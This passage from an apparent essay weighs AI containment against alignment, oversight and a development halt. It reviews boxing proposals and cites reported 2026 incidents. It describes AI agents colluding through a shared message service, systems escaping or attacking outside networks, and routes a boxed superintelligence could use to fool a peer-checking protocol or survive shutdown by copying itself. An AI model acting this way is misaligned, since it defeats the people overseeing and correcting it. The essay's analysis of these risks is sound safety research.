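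These methods work best against a system that deliberately disobeys. Turchin acknowledges that some failures involve no deliberate disobedience. A robot told to remove all round objects from a room might remove somebody's head, believing that its owner wanted this. The Mythos 5 incident was closer to this kind of failure, since the model's reasoning treated a real company's systems as part of a simulation. Turchin also warns that a neural network may act effectively against people without forming a plan that anyone could read.

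The most useful part of his proposal is the idea of a safe operating range. A reactor is controllable partly because some of its neutrons arrive late, which gives the controls time to respond. Turchin's equivalent is a slow oracle that helps people solve problems, as a library does, but can't quickly outsmart them. He guesses the range lies somewhere between a system equal to ten people and one equal to a thousand. He took the lower figure from the number of people a boss in a small organisation typically manages.

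If keepers could hold a system within such a range, they could have a good box even if all four premises about superintelligence were true. The system would never become capable enough to find the harder routes or do the worst harm. The keepers would give up the benefits of superintelligence, but they would still have the equivalent of ten tireless experts, which would be valuable to almost any organisation.

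To stay within the range, keepers have to know its upper limit. Nuclear engineers can calculate when a chain reaction will start to grow, but nobody can make an equivalent calculation for AI. Turchin thinks the danger depends on a combination of skills, knowledge and access that no single score captures. He also allows that a boxed system might suddenly become much more capable without new hardware or changes to its code, just by finding a better way to analyse data. AISI's hardened network held against one OpenAI model but not its successors, which suggests that systems can quickly become capable enough to defeat a particular defence.

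The design also assumes a single program on one computer. Turchin says it would not work for a swarm, and the roughly 1,200 agents that used OpenAI's message board resembled a swarm. Ten copies of a system equal to ten people might be manageable, but a company running a thousand would far exceed his upper figure unless it could keep the copies apart.

Turchin acknowledges the other weaknesses. He considers an eventual failure inevitable because the risk accumulates over time, so he limits the number of uses. The full design might take thousands of people several years, cost billions of dollars and be obsolete by the time it was finished. It might also encourage recklessness, as he believes helmets do among motorcyclists. None of the levels is designed to catch a slow, indirect effect. He borrows an example from the writer Stanisław Lem, in which a computer solves an ecological crisis by changing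 the composition of toothpaste so that fewer people can have children.

### Cheaper boxes for more laboratories

Cost is the starting point for Babcock and colleagues, who thought in 2016 that existing proposals were too burdensome for any competitive AI project to adopt. In their 2017 guidelines, they divided containment into seven subproblems:

| Subproblem | Question for the designers | A difficulty |
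|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | What might the system want, and what could it do? | Forecasts of advanced AI vary widely |
| Security and usability | How much inconvenience will developers accept? | Developers may disable a restriction that gets in their way |
| Concrete mechanisms | Which existing tools can form the box? | Graphics processors need deep access to the machine |
| Sensitive information | What should the system not learn? | Even novels teach psychology |
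| Human factors | How could the system use the people around it? | Plugging in a device may look harmless |
| Tripwires | What should cause an automatic shutdown? | Staff may ignore alarms that seem false |
| Graceful degradation | How does the box survive a flaw in one part? | Its layers have to be different enough not to share the flaw |

Babcock and colleagues tried to cover all seven instead of solving one thoroughly, because a box that neglects any of them is not very secure. Later events have supported their advice. In their 2016 paper, they required that experiments running at the same time have no way to communicate, and a decade later OpenAI's agents used a shared service to leave each other messages. In the 2017 guidelines, they warned that staff might disregard alarms, and in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a run that had triggered one. They also suggested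 in the 2016 paper putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what the researcher could do, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model itself attempt an escape before each real test.

These parallels support the claim that containment is a concrete engineering problem. Specialists had already described at least some of the kinds of failure that occurred in 2026 and had proposed remedies for them.

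A light box can prevent far more escapes than a much more reliable heavy one if enough more laboratories use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 laboratories each build a system that will get out unless something stops it. A heavy box fails only 1 percent of the time, but just five laboratories accept the inconvenience, so about 95 systems get out. A light box fails 20 percent of the time, but 90 laboratories install it, so 28 systems get out, 10 of them unboxed and 18 boxed.

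This answers the premise about usefulness well, at least for testing, where even a fairly tight box hinders developers little. If a system turned out to be more capable than anyone expected, a light box might also hold it until its developers noticed.

The same calculation is much less encouraging if a single escape would be catastrophic, because 28 escapes are then hardly better than 95. Light containment therefore makes sense for systems that can do only limited damage, but it doesn't address the problem if harm grows with capability. Babcock and colleagues write that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and recommend it for testing systems that have more lasting protections, such as value learning and corrigibility. A corrigible system helps its makers correct it, or at least doesn't resist. They think a system with both protections would not need a box.

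In 2016, no tool met all their requirements for a container, although they thought developers could make a lot of progress by layering several. The software that operates graphics processors is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, so a flaw in it could be serious. A large AI system also runs on many connected machines, and most sandboxes protect only one. Even safe programming languages don't prevent every attack, because some calculations can disturb the memory chips themselves. In an attack called RowHammer, researchers used a script on a web page to corrupt a computer's memory this way.

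### Superintelligences that check one another

The most ambitious proposal takes on the containment of superintelligence itself, which Turchin considers hopeless and Babcock and colleagues consider very hard. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes until some of them become aligned. They can't communicate with people or directly with one another. They can only post certain items to a shared record:

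- proofs that they are aligned, each with an automatic description of the system's hardware and software;
- requests to modify themselves;
- reports that another system has hidden a message in its posts.

The other systems judge each item without seeing one another's judgements. A system gains reputation for correct judgements and loses it for wrong ones. It leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof. If the others confirm that a system hid a message, the protocol terminates that system.

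Since no person judges the items, the protocol needs another way to decide which judgements are correct. Negozio compares this to the problem facing a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor asks each one separately which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, while liars who didn't prepare for the question probably won't. The protocol likewise looks for the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another, and treats the majority view in that group as correct.

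Negozio's protocol is an unusual answer to the premise that a more capable system finds more routes out. It uses superintelligences as the keepers, whereas the argument against boxing assumes that the system becomes more capable than its keepers. It also removes the human guard whom a system might persuade. Carlsmith expects the keepers of a superintelligence to need trustworthy AI, and the protocol is meant to get trustworthy judgements from systems that nobody trusts.

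Negozio proves that the method works under certain conditions, including that each honest system errs independently on less than half of the items. If two honest systems each err 10 percent of the time, they agree on 82 percent of items, because both are right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. Any pair that includes a dishonest system has exactly a 50 percent chance of agreeing on each item. With ten systems and error rates of 10 percent, Negozio's formula gives a chance of at least 99.8 percent that 250 judgements are enough to identify the honest group.

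This proof depends almost entirely on its assumption about dishonest systems. Under that assumption, two honest systems would be enough to defeat ninety-eight dishonest ones. Negozio justifies it by saying that there are endless ways to lie and the systems can't agree on one. But some lies are easy to choose independently. Negozio assumes that the systems want to be released, so several of them might approve every proof of alignment. If six out of ten systems did this, they would always agree with one another, and the protocol would classify them as the honest group.

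A system could also judge honestly for years, build a high reputation and then lie only about the one proof that matters to it. It would agree with the honest systems almost all the time, but the mathematical proof behind the design assumes that no dishonest system does. Even honest systems might make the same mistakes as one another, as the AI-written programs did in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

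Negozio lists further limitations. Running many superintelligences would take enormous computing power, and the proposal doesn't explain how to create them or make them different enough. It also leaves the physical box unspecified, although everything else depends on it. If one system broke out, or found a way to exchange messages without the others noticing, their agreement would no longer mean much.

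Negozio admits that using several boxes also raises the chance that at least one fails. If each box independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one escape from ten boxes is about 10 percent. Negozio also suggests running several groups in parallel and having the candidates for release audit one another, because a single aligned candidate could then expose the rest. Five groups of ten would raise the chance of an escape to about 39 percent.

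Until the first release, these systems are as useless to people as a computer sealed in concrete. The protocol then ends containment by releasing a superintelligence based on a proof that no person has checked. Negozio deliberately leaves people out of the checking because they might not understand the proof and a superintelligence might deceive them.

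## Whether the other strategies are stronger

Alignment, oversight and a halt to development all have gaps too, so the gaps in even the best containment systems don't by themselves make containment the weakest strategy. Ranking the four fairly means applying the same criteria to each: whether it keeps working as AI systems become more capable, whether it leaves them useful, whether it constrains developers who don't want to adopt it, and what happens when it partly fails.

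| | Containment | Alignment | Oversight | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work as capability grows? | Less and less | Yes, if people can achieve it | Less and less, unless the overseers improve too | Yes, while everyone complies |
| Does it leave systems useful? | Only if the box is loose | Yes | Mostly, with some delay | Yes for existing and narrow systems, but nobody gets stronger general ones |
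| Does it bind unwilling developers? | No | No | Only where the law requires it | Yes, if governments enforce it |
| What happens when it partly fails? | The system gets out, perhaps setting off an alarm | The system may pursue wrong goals unnoticed | Some harmful actions get through | The least cautious developers may pull ahead |

### As systems become more capable

In theory, alignment is the strongest strategy. If a system's goals really match what people intend, greater ability makes it more helpful, and nobody has to outwit it. Containment and oversight both pit people, or machines they trust, against the system.

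But developers have to align the system and then confirm that they have succeeded. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from AISI, write that "Alignment is not solved". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the models' behaviour or just taught them to do well on the tests.

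Interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, might get around this problem, because a system that only pretends to behave well still has to work out its real plan internally. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team was concentrating on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from full reverse-engineering. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. The Anthropic team's tools already support monitors that the company uses, but they are not yet reliable enough to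 be a primary line of defence.

Neither team has given up on alignment. Lindsey says one reason for the change is that models have misbehaved and someone has to find out why. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people need other ways to see what the models are doing. Still, two leading developers no longer make it their main aim to explain a model fully, which would have been the most direct way to check its goals.

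Partial explanations help more with finding problems than with ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that failing to find any "tells us little". Nanda also doubts that any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

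Growing capability weakens oversight as well. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are declining, some faster than they had expected. Overseers can use AI themselves, and they can respond to a new trick as it happens, which a containment barrier can't do. But they still have to keep up with the system they watch, so oversight has much the same long-term weakness as containment.

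A halt avoids this contest because nobody builds the dangerous system. Its enforcers only have to outwit companies and governments, but their job also gets harder as algorithms improve, because people can then train an equally capable system with fewer chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has made one of the fullest recent cases for a halt. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of that case proposes restrictions on publishing algorithmic improvements because they make a halt harder to enforce.

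### What people would give up

Alignment limits a system's usefulness the least, because an aligned system could safely use all the channels that containment would close. Oversight slows a system somewhat, particularly when a person has to approve each action.

The losses from a halt depend on what it covers. MIRI expects many uses of AI to continue during a long moratorium, including narrow systems that help with biology and medicine. People would give up more capable general systems and whatever those systems might have discovered. Amodei (2026) estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a commercial interest in continuing, but he also has a personal reason to care about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

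Strictly containing a superintelligence would deprive society of nearly as much benefit as a halt would, and still leave a dangerous system to guard. This is a good reason to prefer a halt, provided that governments can enforce one. For weaker systems, moderately strict containment is better than a halt because it preserves most of their value.

### Systems built elsewhere

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI system on Earth is dangerous. Boxing and alignment are both local. Even if one laboratory boxes its system perfectly and another aligns its own perfectly, a third can still build a system that is neither boxed nor aligned. Critics are therefore right that a box does nothing about other laboratories, but the objection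 applies equally to aligning a single system.

Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups:

- people ban advanced AI or otherwise prevent it;
- the first superintelligent AI stops anyone from creating another;
- many AI systems keep one another in check;
- people enhance themselves with AI or become part of it.

A local solution can become global if countries agree to require it everywhere, or if the first system that uses it becomes powerful enough to control all the others. An aligned system could do the second, but a boxed one hardly could, because a box is meant to stop a system from gaining that kind of power. This gives alignment an advantage, though an alarming one. Turchin and colleagues warn that if people believe the first advanced AI could take over the world, they have a reason to turn AI into a weapon. A hidden mistake in the dominant system's goals would also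 affect everybody.

Containment may be easier to require by agreement, because inspectors can check a network connection more easily than a system's goals. However, they would miss any channel they had not thought of.

Most oversight is local too, and much of it is voluntary. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing advanced systems. The institute wants to help develop better ones but is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic has committed to this, but its promise doesn't bind its competitors, so Amodei asks governments to require it of them.

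### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

MIRI compares a halt with three other strategies: a race by the United States to build superintelligence first, light regulation that leaves decisions to companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. The halt is the only one of the four that is global by design, and MIRI concludes that no other strategy keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low.

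The plan has two stages. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development. They could then use it for a short pause or a long moratorium. MIRI hopes that countries could agree on the first stage even while they disagree about the second. Enforcement would rely heavily on tracking advanced chips, and tracking would become much less promising if the chip supply chain grew.

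The usual criticism of pauses is that they are impractical. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin describes a belief in the industry that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. An indefinite pause seems unrealistic to anyone who accepts this. Martin also compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure to keep going, and AI shares fell after company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026.

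In 2019, Turchin and colleagues argued that a ban was unfeasible in a divided world and would probably help only bad actors. An agency strong enough to enforce it would amount to a world government built to contain AI, and they doubted that countries would create one unless a spectacular accident happened first. They also noted that shutting the world's roughly 200 chip factories might not be enough, because people may already own enough computers to build advanced AI.

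MIRI agrees that an accident might produce the political will, but argues that governments shouldn't wait for one, because the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. Opinion among people who build AI has also moved since 2019. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world does not yet have the tools to control the pace of automated AI research and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

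When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. But he wants to slow development while training continues, which is much less than the halt MIRI wants. Governments have been less united than the companies. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reports mixed reactions from policymakers, and *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (TechRadar, 2026) reports that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic".

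A halt would in some ways be containment applied to the whole AI industry, and one missed project could defeat it. If 20 groups each tried to build a forbidden system and inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each, the chance of catching all 20 would be only about 36 percent. But the inspectors would be looking for large data centres run by people, which is much easier than anticipating a superintelligence. The main doubt about a halt is therefore whether governments want it enough, not whether it can be done, which is the main doubt about long-term containment.

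### When a strategy partly fails

Containment fails badly when a single escape is irreversible. A weaker system's escape can do limited damage, and people can learn from it before a worse one happens.

The premise that harm grows with capability counts against imperfect alignment as well as imperfect containment. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than those that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused a catastrophe. In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

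Partial oversight is most useful when people can undo the harm. A monitor that catches nine out of ten bad actions is valuable if the tenth deletes a file that has a backup, but not if the tenth releases a dangerous virus. A monitor also helps only if it is running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running during the July attack, so the attack doesn't show that the system would have failed.

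Even a partial halt could give researchers more time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before systems reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. Amodei sees little point in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time. A partial halt does more harm if careful developers stop and a careless one is only a few months behind.

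### Whether safety measures can backfire

Partial success may even be worse than none. A low levee lets a small flood ruin a few fields. A higher one keeps the land dry for decades, so people build a town there, and the flood that finally comes over the top is a disaster. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give an argument about AI with a similar structure:

1. Some serious failure of AI safety is bound to happen.
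2. On average, failures do more damage when the AI involved is stronger.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure to a time when AI is stronger.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It seems to follow that people shouldn't adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which step is wrong.

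An optimist can reject the first step by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. An optimist can also reject the second step by arguing that people can limit the damage even if failures are inevitable. Cappelen and colleagues treat containment as a way of limiting damage. They answer that limiting damage runs into the same difficulties as preventing it, although they accept that a measure that does both may be worthwhile. Containment often does both, since it can stop an escape attempt and restrict what an escaped system can reach.

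The most persuasive reply is to count all the failures, not just the first. Suppose there would be one failure a year, with the cost starting at $1 billion and doubling each year. A box that prevents failures for five years and then breaks leaves a single loss of $32 billion. Without the box, the six failures would cost $63 billion in total. The box makes the first failure 32 times as bad but roughly halves the total loss.

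The result changes if the first failure would have frightened everyone into stopping. The world would then have lost only $1 billion without the box, and $31 billion more with it. The argument is therefore strongest if people learn from small disasters but not from near misses. Cappelen and colleagues accept that it can be right to prevent a small disaster when a larger one will come regardless. But they suspect that safety measures could make the larger one happen sooner, because AI that looks safe attracts more investment.

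The 2026 incidents helped prompt the calls for a slowdown, which suggests that people do learn from small failures. But they can learn much the same lesson from an escape attempt that is blocked and recorded, without any harm to outsiders. This depends largely on operators publishing such attempts, since quietly fixing the flaw may leave others less aware of the danger.

The argument gives no reason to rank containment below alignment or oversight, because those also postpone failures while AI grows stronger. It largely doesn't apply to a halt, which would stop that growth. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as one policy that might follow from their reasoning.

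Sotala and Yampolskiy had a simpler worry, that a team that installs a basic box may feel falsely secure and neglect other precautions. The rival strategies carry the same risk. A good score on an alignment test could reassure a company that has merely trained its model to pass, and Henry concedes that an interpretability result showing no problems could also reassure people falsely.

It is sensible to specify what each security measure allows. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its security. It resumed most of its testing once the first phase of that work was complete, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It is much safer to treat stronger containment as permission to run particular tests than as proof that the models are harmless.

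### Enough alone, or useful alongside the others

The usual ranking merges two questions: which strategy would be enough by itself, and which adds most to the others.

Containment probably ranks last on the first question, at least for superintelligence. Alignment could make a system safe no matter how capable it became, although other people's systems would remain a danger. A halt could keep everyone safe for as long as it lasted. Oversight is closer to containment because both need keepers who can match the system, but overseers can at least adapt.

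A weak strategy can add more protection than a strong one if it fails for different reasons than the strategies already in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment fails 30 percent of the time, oversight 40 percent and containment 60 percent, and that disaster happens only if every strategy in use fails. Suppose also that a badly aligned system usually deceives its overseers, so oversight fails 80 percent of the time when alignment fails. Containment fails 60 percent of the time whether or not the system is aligned.

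| Strategies in use | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Containment alone | 60% |
| Oversight alone | 40% |
| Alignment alone | 30% |
| Alignment and oversight | 24% |
| Alignment and containment | 18% |
| All three | 14% |

Containment is the worst strategy to use alone but the best to combine with alignment, because a system that can fool its overseers still has to escape containment. However, if the system is so capable that containment fails 95 percent of the time, alignment and containment together fail 28.5 percent of the time, and oversight becomes the better addition to alignment. Containment is therefore the best addition only for systems it has a fair chance of holding.

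Nanda judges interpretability in a similar way, arguing that its value for systems short of superintelligence is enough to justify the investment.

The table also leaves out some of what containment contributes. Researchers who gain an extra year for alignment will want to experiment on very capable models, and they need somewhere safe to run them. A halt depends on containment too, because an off switch works only on machines that people can find. If a model has already copied itself to unknown computers, it could keep running even after governments shut down every registered data centre.
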